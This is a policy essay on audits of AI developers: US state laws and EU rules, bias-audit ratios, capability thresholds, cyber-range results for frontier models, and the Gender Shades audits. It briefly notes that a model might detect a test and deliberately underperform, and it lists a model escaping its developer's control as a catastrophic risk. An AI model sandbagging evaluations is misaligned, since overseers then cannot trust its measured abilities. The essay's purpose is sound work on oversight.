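New York City made employers responsible for audits, and most of them use software that another company built. The frontier laws of 2026 apply directly to the companies that build the models, or to their auditors. In July Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. In September California adopted two laws on who may do such audits, and Virginia paid for a study. The European Union has a voluntary code for developers of advanced models, and since 2023 it has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

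### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure but not audits. A large developer must publish a safety framework (a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks) and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets AI companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the relevant expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence and relies on government bodies to verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

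Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But its audit requirement has no counterpart in either state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

California's *SB 1047*, an earlier bill that never became law, would have required yearly independent audits from January 2026. It would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so auditors would have had a standard that the developer didn't write. The Illinois law contains no such ban.

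### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. If such a developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must hire an auditor every year from January 2028.

The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework, and to review it every year. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the security of model weights, the response to serious incidents, and the risks from models that the developer uses only internally. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

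These rules concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The audit does not cover discrimination or most everyday harms.

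The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator could accept large amounts of free model access from a company it audits, as METR did with OpenAI.

Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. For security reasons, the developer may require auditors to read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention testing a model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, and a developer could reply that the documents are enough.

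The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest and the kinds of information they reviewed. These disclosures would help readers spot an audit based on little more than paperwork. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain any redactions. However, the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028.

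State officials may see no more of an audit report than the public does. The developer sends them the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer can redact that version too. Another part of the Act exempts any unredacted reports that officials hold from public records requests. The drafters therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but the audit provisions give them no clear right to do so. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, wanted regulators to receive the full report in some cases.

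The maximum civil penalty for a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework is $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

California has started by regulating the auditors. Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 without joining a public register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses whether a company has the internal controls and processes it needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen would not obviously count, so some frontier evaluators might never have to register.

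Applicants to the register supply contact details, any certifications, a short description of their services and an account of the standards they use. The law does not require the state to check their competence before listing them, so registration is not a licence. The law still requires auditors to be competent, and anyone can report misconduct to the agency that keeps the register. The agency can investigate an auditor and remove it after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

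Auditors may not audit systems they helped to build, or assign anyone who in the previous 12 months held a responsible job at the company in the area under audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final law only bars the people doing the audit from seeking a job there while it is under way, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

AB 1405 requires auditors to state what they did not examine and where they lacked access or evidence. HireVue's description of its own limited audit shows why this rule is useful. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The law protects an auditor's employees if they report that the auditor has broken these rules, but it doesn't clearly protect them if they warn about the developer's models.

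Earlier drafts of the companion law, SB 813, would have done much more. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. A later draft, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors' assessments.

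Legislators dropped both ideas. The final text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to publish criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. No developer has to hire one. In court, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Virginia has only requested a study. In HB 797 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026), the state asked a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether it should create a framework for verification organisations and, if so, whether it could license them. Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists a budget of $25,000, about a twelfth of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cheapest audit of a single AI system.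 The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of these measures, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

### Europe's code and its platform audits

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they meet these duties. Signatories write their own safety framework, as developers do in Illinois, but also agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model itself.

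The code allows two exceptions. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The nearest working precedent for Illinois is the Digital Services Act, which covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor has a right of access to relevant data and premises, and gives a verdict of positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the verdict is anything other than positive, the platform must adopt a written response to the recommendations within a month and justify rejecting any of them. An auditor cannot have sold the platform related non-audit services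 in the previous year, and cannot audit it for more than ten consecutive years.

The first platform audit reports came out in late 2024, most of them by large accounting firms, the kind Terzis, Veale and Gaumann worried about. Companies that are legally required to be audited can therefore find auditors fairly quickly, though this doesn't show that the auditors do the job well. The platform audits share a difficulty with the Illinois ones. A platform assesses its own systemic risks and chooses its own remedies, and the auditor must then judge both against a law that leaves "systemic risk" very broad.

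| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | EU code of practice | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides who is covered? | The law, by computing power and revenue | No developer has to be audited | Developers choose whether to sign | The European Commission, by number of users |
| What is the standard? | The Act and the developer's own framework | State law, with industry standards where they exist | The developer's own framework and the code | The Act, including duties to assess and reduce risk |
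| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The developer | The company that wants an audit | The developer picks | The platform |
| What may the auditor see? | Materials it reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | No right of access, but the report must state any gaps | The model, with adequate access for testing | Relevant data and premises |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | Details about the auditor, not the audit | Summaries, where needed to deal with risks | The report, minus confidential parts |
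| Who checks the auditor? | No body has this task | A state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | No body has this task, but the EU's AI Office receives results | No separate body, but the Commission receives the reports |
| What follows a bad result? | Possible fines if the developer broke the Act or its framework | Nothing automatic | The developer must weigh it when judging the risk | A written response within a month, and possible fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover |

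### What Illinois does better than New York

The clearest improvement is in how the laws define who is covered. Tests based on computing power and revenue leave much less room for interpretation than New York's test of how heavily an employer relies on a score, though only the developer knows exactly how much computing power it used.

Illinois will also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement starting in January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. A researcher could then look for the audit of each company on the list. Because every company on the list needs an audit, a missing one would mean the company is late or in breach. Companies that fail to file would be absent from the list, but there are few large frontier developers and most are well known.

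Another improvement is that the company responsible for the audit also has the evidence, unlike most employers in New York. An Illinois auditor deals directly with the developer and has a legal right to materials. Developers also pay fees that cover the cost of administering the law, so the state should find it harder to blame weak enforcement on a lack of money, as New York's department did.

An unfavorable audit also matters more in Illinois than in New York. A frontier developer that fails to follow its framework breaks the Illinois law, and the auditor's report could help prove the violation.

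These thresholds would still exempt a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue, or a developer that built a similarly capable model with less computing power. Legislators can lower the thresholds if this happens.

### What Illinois may repeat

The most serious weakness is the standard, because Illinois specifies which subjects a developer's framework must cover but hardly anything about how strict it must be. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that can shut down a power grid unaided, but makes no promise about models that help a skilled human attacker do it. If the developer then releases a model of the second kind, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance, much as privacy assessors gave Google good marks against goals that Google had set.

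Auditing a company against its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. A detailed, demanding framework gives the auditor many chances to find a breach, which can lead to a fine. A developer that writes only "we will apply appropriate safeguards" gives the auditor very little to test. The Act limits this problem slightly by requiring a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so weakening a promise should at least attract attention. The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls, and can therefore criticize more than departures from the framework's wording.

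Checking a company against its own framework still has some value. Before the Act, outsiders mostly had to take a developer's word that it followed its framework, and the watchdog complaint about OpenAI's missing risk assessments suggests that this is worth checking. But a clean Illinois audit is evidence that the company followed its framework, not that its models are safe.

Illinois also lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor, as New York and the old system in Gujarat did. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, but that removes only the crudest form of pressure. It does not require auditor rotation or a second team to repeat a sample of the work. Its fines apply only to developers, so an auditor that misses something obvious faces no penalty under the Act.

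### A profession that does not yet exist

CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that Illinois requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but no agreed equivalent exists for judging whether a developer has handled the risk of a cyberattack properly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, partly because it is hard to build tests that measure what they are meant to. When California was considering AB 1405, a software industry group raised a similar concern that auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to another California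 Assembly analysis.

Illinois needs very few auditors, which partly answers the objection. If ten developers each needed a team of ten, they would need 100 people in total. The field has only a few hundred specialists, many of whom already work for evaluators or government institutes, so finding that many would be hard but not impossible. Brundage and colleagues also thought their two lower levels of audit were achievable by mid-2026, given investment, and developers have until 2028.

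A compliance audit is also easier to staff than a full test of a frontier model. Much of it consists of reading decision records and checking whether people followed a procedure, which accountants do routinely. The Act lets an audit firm contract with technical experts instead of employing them. Requiring audits by law can also create a supply of auditors, as it did in New York.

The New York experience also suggests a stronger form of the objection, that many firms will offer audits before anyone can tell which of them are competent. Price competition would then favour the quickest and least thorough. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues from the profession's side that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

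Accountants are already moving into AI assurance. In October 2026 their main US professional body launched an AI assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification covers business risk from AI systems, not whether a model could help someone kill 50 people. California's AB 1405 also makes it easier for accountants to meet its independence standards. They count as meeting them if they follow their profession's own rules, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. The board has long experience of disciplining accountants, but AB 1405 does not require it to have any expertise in frontier models.

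California's rules will not be ready in time to help Illinois either. California's criteria for expert auditors are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, and its register opens a year later. Illinois does not require its auditors to meet those criteria or join the register. When evaluators are scarce, the European code lets a developer go ahead without one. This is practical, but it removes the check when a model is so unusual that few people can test it. Illinois makes no such exception, so developers will have to hire an auditor even during a shortage.

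The first Illinois audits will therefore probably shape the profession more than any written standard. The state's emergency management agency must report every year from January 2029 and can recommend changes to the Act, which gives the state an early chance to correct mistakes. The agency could ask for the power to reject a developer's choice of auditor, or to have a second team repeat part of an audit.

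## Disparity ratios and capability thresholds as pass marks

An auditor in Illinois will have to judge whether a developer followed its own safety framework. At OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the framework depends on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or hold a model back. The auditor therefore needs to know whether a model has reached one. Bias auditors in the United States have long had a simpler pass mark, the four-fifths rule.

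### Where the 0.8 comes from

The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which have been in effect since 1978, according to Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*. Federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note.

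The legal test comes from the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An employer can be liable under them for a practice that disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended it to. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) sets out the steps. The worker first links unequal results to a particular practice. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example because it predicts who will do the job well. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would meet the employer's needs.

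A ratio below 0.8 therefore raises the question of discrimination without settling it. A hospital might still have a good defence if its demanding practical exam for surgeons produced a ratio of 0.7.

The rule is easy to use because it relies on selections that have already happened. The auditor doesn't have to predict what the tool might do or understand how it works, so the same division works for a typing test, a neural network or a manager's judgment. Two auditors with the same records should also get the same answer if they agree on the comparison group, but New York's auditors often did not agree.

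### Luck, large samples and targets

A fixed ratio doesn't account for sample size. Suppose a perfectly fair tool gives every applicant a 50 per cent chance of selection. If 10 men and 10 women apply, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about 56 per cent of the time. With 100 of each, this drops to about 11 per cent, and with 1,000 of each it practically never happens.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool passes, although it selected 900 fewer women and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The Guidelines allow for both cases, but people who quote only the 0.8 threshold leave this out. Agencies may disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers, and may act on a higher one if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

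The number also gives companies a target. *Null Compliance* describes the rule as a convention ingrained in hiring, and argues that employers and developers have a strong incentive to aim for it because doing so reduces scrutiny. This does some good, since pymetrics presumably discarded some unfair models when it refused to release those that failed the rule.

But a company can also reach the target without making its tool fairer. Gerchick and colleagues mention "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or models that give the most flattering figures. Suppose a tool's true ratio is 0.75. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, where the tool selects half the men, it has about a 35 per cent chance of passing by luck. An auditor who draws five such samples and publishes the best will report a pass almost nine times in ten.

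### The federal dispute of 2026

The federal government has turned against the rule's legal basis. In 2025 an executive order rejected much of disparate-impact liability. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. On 9 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered that they were not, and it named the Uniform Guidelines among the documents that relied on that interpretation.

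The opinion would make a disparate-impact claim much harder to win. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose. The person complaining must prove that the practice directly caused the unequal results and identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer.

The department's main objection is that the Guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal outcomes. As with other targets, an employer worried about a low ratio could improve its test, or it could quietly take race into account until the figures looked better. The department's announcement includes no evidence of how often employers quietly used race. The Guidelines also let an employer keep a test that it can justify, which weakens the claim that they forced anyone to discriminate,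 though the cost of defending a test in court does put pressure on employers.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. Burrows argues that the law has the right test for any screening device, including an AI system, which is whether the device measures what the job requires. On this view, unequal results are a reason to apply that test.

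The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). But the EEOC withdrew two other documents, each nearly 40 years old, on 30 June (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). A disparate-impact case that may affect employment law is also heading to the Supreme Court.

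Auditors can keep calculating the ratio whatever happens, but the likelihood that a federal agency will act on a low one has changed. An employer deciding how seriously to take an audit will care about that likelihood at least as much as the ratio itself.

### What a capability threshold measures

Unlike a selection rate, a capability threshold concerns what a model could do if someone used it to cause harm, and auditors should preferably assess this before anyone has tried.

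OpenAI's highest level for cyber risk, "Critical", is an example. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), a model reaches it in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The definition contains no number, and somebody has to decide how many systems are "many", how well defended a "hardened" target must be, and what counts as new.

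Evaluators replace these questions with tasks they can score, but the score depends not only on the model but also on elicitation (how hard and how skilfully the testers try to bring out its best performance), the tools they provide and how long they let it run. The UK AI Security Institute measures cyber ability partly by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, that estimate was for a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. With a higher limit, models might have completed longer tasks.

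The choice of tasks matters as well. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an AI security firm tested two OpenAI models on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model was clearly better at every level below Elite. But both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and the older model did worse on Easy challenges than on any others except the Elite ones, none of which it solved. This suggests either that people and AI models find different things difficult or that the groups contained too few challenges to rank reliably. In either case, if a developer set its threshold at "Hard" because no model had mastered "Medium", a model could cross that threshold unexpectedly.

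### What no successes can prove

The zeros for Elite challenges look more definite than the other figures, but how reassuring they are depends on how many times each model attempted them.

The rough 3/*n* limit for an outside auditor's queries applies here too, and it comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model has a true success rate of *p* on some task. If its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all 100 of them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. At a success rate of 1 per cent, this is 37 per cent, so 100 failures would be unsurprising. At 3 per cent it is just under 5 per cent. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no successes is exactly 5 per cent, or about 2.95 per cent for 100 attempts. Other numbers of attempts give these limits:

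| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A 3 per cent success rate is not reassuring if the attacker can keep trying, because another 100 attempts at that rate would produce at least one success about 95 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a faulty tool or misleading instruction causes every attempt to fail, a hundred failures provide almost no more evidence than one. Testers can reduce this problem by varying the instructions and tools, and by reading some failed attempts to find out what went wrong.

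Even if the attempts are independent, the limit applies only to the method the testers used, and only if the model did not detect the test and underperform as a result. More attempts reduce sampling error but not the error from poor elicitation, which only better methods can reduce. Testers can get some idea of how large the elicitation error is by increasing the budget or trying stronger methods until the results stop improving.

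### The Zero Energy test

A success is much easier to interpret. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into). The network belongs to an invented company doing sensitive research. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range had no deliberately planted way in, unlike an earlier one. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure ability rather than willingness.

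GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost of a successful run:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
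| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The calculation for zero successes also applies when every attempt succeeds. Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on this range, at 95 per cent confidence. Twelve failures would not have ruled out a true rate as high as 22 per cent.

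A model's result can depend on its budget. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they started roughly where an attacker who had already gained some access would, though without login details. Automated security controls were running, but no human team was watching for intruders. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in. They had no internet access, which probably made their task harder. Thesis9 reports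 that the institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities.

The institute says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. They are most relevant to the second part of the definition, since each model, given only a broad goal, devised and carried out its own attack on a hardened network. They are weaker evidence for the first part, which concerns many real-world critical systems, because the test used one simulated company. Arguably, a network without defenders is also not fully hardened. The institute disagrees, and the definition isn't precise enough to settle the matter.

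Before this result, on 7 August, OpenAI announced after a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold. It paused internal work with the model unless the work met stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. Mathrubhumi reports that GPT-6 Astra, unveiled on 3 September, was the first model rated "Critical", and that OpenAI had delayed public access to it.

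"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard of proof when tests can confirm an ability but not its absence. It works like a low impact ratio under Title VII, where doubt is enough to make the company justify itself. But an employer has to persuade a court, while OpenAI made the rating itself and decided what safeguards would be enough. It released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cyber requests and a more permissive version for approved security users. An auditor could check whether those measures were in place, but deciding whether they were adequate for a "Critical" model would require a judgement separate from the rating.

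### Weapons that nobody may build

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated company, but they cannot let it help someone make a biological weapon, so they use safer substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or harmless procedures that require similar skills.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change before it happened.

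The doubt is reasonable. Testers can check a model's advice on a known procedure against what specialists already know, but they have no such reference for a novel weapon, and nobody can safely test whether a proposal would work. Experts have to judge how far the model is from an ability that no one has seen, and two careful groups might disagree without either having made a mistake. Anthropic's judgement may still be right, but an auditor should ask what result would have led the company to decide otherwise.

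*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) came closer to measuring an outcome than most tests, which measure what a model knows or can do. The researchers recruited 153 novices to carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory and randomly assigned some to have help from AI models and the rest to use only the internet. Like a bias audit, the trial compared the success rates of two groups.

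AI help made no significant difference to whether people finished the core set of tasks. Four people finished in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) and five in the group without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, just below four-fifths, but it would be absurd to conclude from a difference of one person that AI made people worse at biology.

The trial is good evidence against a dramatic benefit to novices from the models it tested, but it can't exclude a modest one. So few people finished that a rough 95 per cent range for the effect of AI on the completion rate runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and the upper end would mean that AI nearly doubled the rate. The group with AI did slightly better on four out of five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from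 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial also provides little evidence about Mythos 5.2. It tested models more than a year older and did not include trained scientists, who may be better able to use a model for something new. A trial takes months to run and publish, and developers release new models in the meantime, so safety auditors who wait for outcomes get results about older models. Hiring auditors rarely have this problem because employers create new records every day.

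### What a threshold can borrow

Developers could make their thresholds more like the four-fifths rule by fixing a number in advance. For example, a developer might promise to withhold a model until outsiders have tested its safeguards if the model completes a named cyber range even once in 60 runs, with safeguards off and a stated budget for each run. Sixty runs would give about a 95 per cent chance of catching a model that succeeds one time in 20, compared with 64 per cent for 20 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the 60 runs would total roughly $10,000.

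The promise has to specify the number of runs, the budget and the tools, or the developer can pass by making a half-hearted attempt. Evaluators should report an uncertainty interval for the success rate and say separately how much effort they put into elicitation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, which would make it harder for the company to pick a convenient test. This conflicts somewhat with fixing a number in advance. One solution is to treat the fixed test as a minimum. A model that fails to complete the range would not automatically pass, and the auditor could still raise the alarm on other evidence.

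A fixed capability test also becomes less useful as models improve. The UK institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used. Once most models can complete a range, it no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest, and the developer needs a harder test or a different promise. The four-fifths rule has kept the same threshold since 1978 because it compares groups with each other, so better hiring tools don't make it obsolete.

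The consequence should be just as definite, such as "no outside access until a named evaluator has failed to break the safeguards within a set budget". A law or contract would make the promise harder to withdraw, though in the federal dispute over hiring, even a consequence with decades of official support weakened within months.

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing how a hiring tool works, but a capability threshold depends on a theory of how harm would happen. A cyber or biology test always relies on assumptions about who might misuse the model, what skills and resources they would have, and which step would otherwise stop them. If those assumptions are wrong, a precise score only makes the mistake look more credible. Developers can check the assumptions when they have outcome data. For example, they could run their current biology tests on the mid-2025 models that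 Hong and colleagues used. If those models score highly on a test even though they gave novices little help in the laboratory, a high score on that test is weak evidence that a newer model would help novices much more.

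## Naming companies in public and keeping dangerous findings secret

After an audit, someone has to decide who may read the result. Researchers who audited face analysis software in 2017 and 2018 named the companies when they published the error rates, and the second audit checked whether the companies named in the first had improved. Auditors of frontier models can't simply copy this approach, because some of their findings could help an attacker.

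### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classification software, which labels the face in a photograph as male or female. Companies sold this software as an online service, so the researchers needed only a customer's access.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set because the existing ones consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of one that the US government released in 2015. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and chose these countries partly because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three types as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the new set.

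In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. The error rates were:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

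IBM's service was right 88 per cent of the time overall, but it misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and almost none of the lighter-skinned men. A buyer who knew only the overall figure would not have guessed that the errors were so uneven.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, since its portraits were consistent and showed people with a wide range of skin types. All three services still did worst on darker-skinned women.

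### Private notice, then public names

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the paper to the three companies, with the company names removed. IBM's chief research scientist said he had replied to Buolamwini "pretty much right away", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). The New York Times reported the results and named the companies 52 days after the paper was sent. Counting from the same date, IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

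Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits, which they had not shared with any company. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups, in rounded percentage points:

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
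|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 21 | 2 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34 | 4 |
| IBM | Yes | 34 | 17 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 23 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31 |

The named companies' overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so they had not closed the gap by making the service worse for men.

### Did naming cause the improvement?

The follow-up can't prove that the first audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in May 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police used its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so the comparison group wasn't random. If that audit had already prompted Kairos to work on the problem, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

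Microsoft and IBM both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is some direct evidence that it mattered. The biggest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that group had the most errors to correct and Microsoft already had none for lighter-skinned men.

Even if the audit caused the changes, the companies may not have been responding to publicity. They were notified privately seven weeks before the press coverage, though they may have acted on that notice because they expected publicity. Amazon's reason for making changes is also unclear. Buolamwini emailed its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018, and Amazon says it made significant improvements that November, two months before the follow-up named it. But the ACLU had also published a critical test of Amazon's face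 recognition that year. To separate the effects of private notice and publicity, researchers could notify ten companies privately, publicly name five of them at random, and retest all ten.

A later audit suggests that companies mainly fix the tasks that auditors test. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested three services in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. They measured how accurately each service judged gender and age, counting an age as correct if it was within eight years. The gaps between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points, were:

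| Company | Earlier public audit of gender classification | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Three companies are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a warning for safety auditors. If a developer knows that evaluators publish results on cyberattacks, it may strengthen its cyber safeguards and neglect others.

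The pressure to improve can also cause new harm. After the first audit, IBM built a database of a million faces to help make such software less biased. It took the photographs from Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to be in a face recognition dataset.

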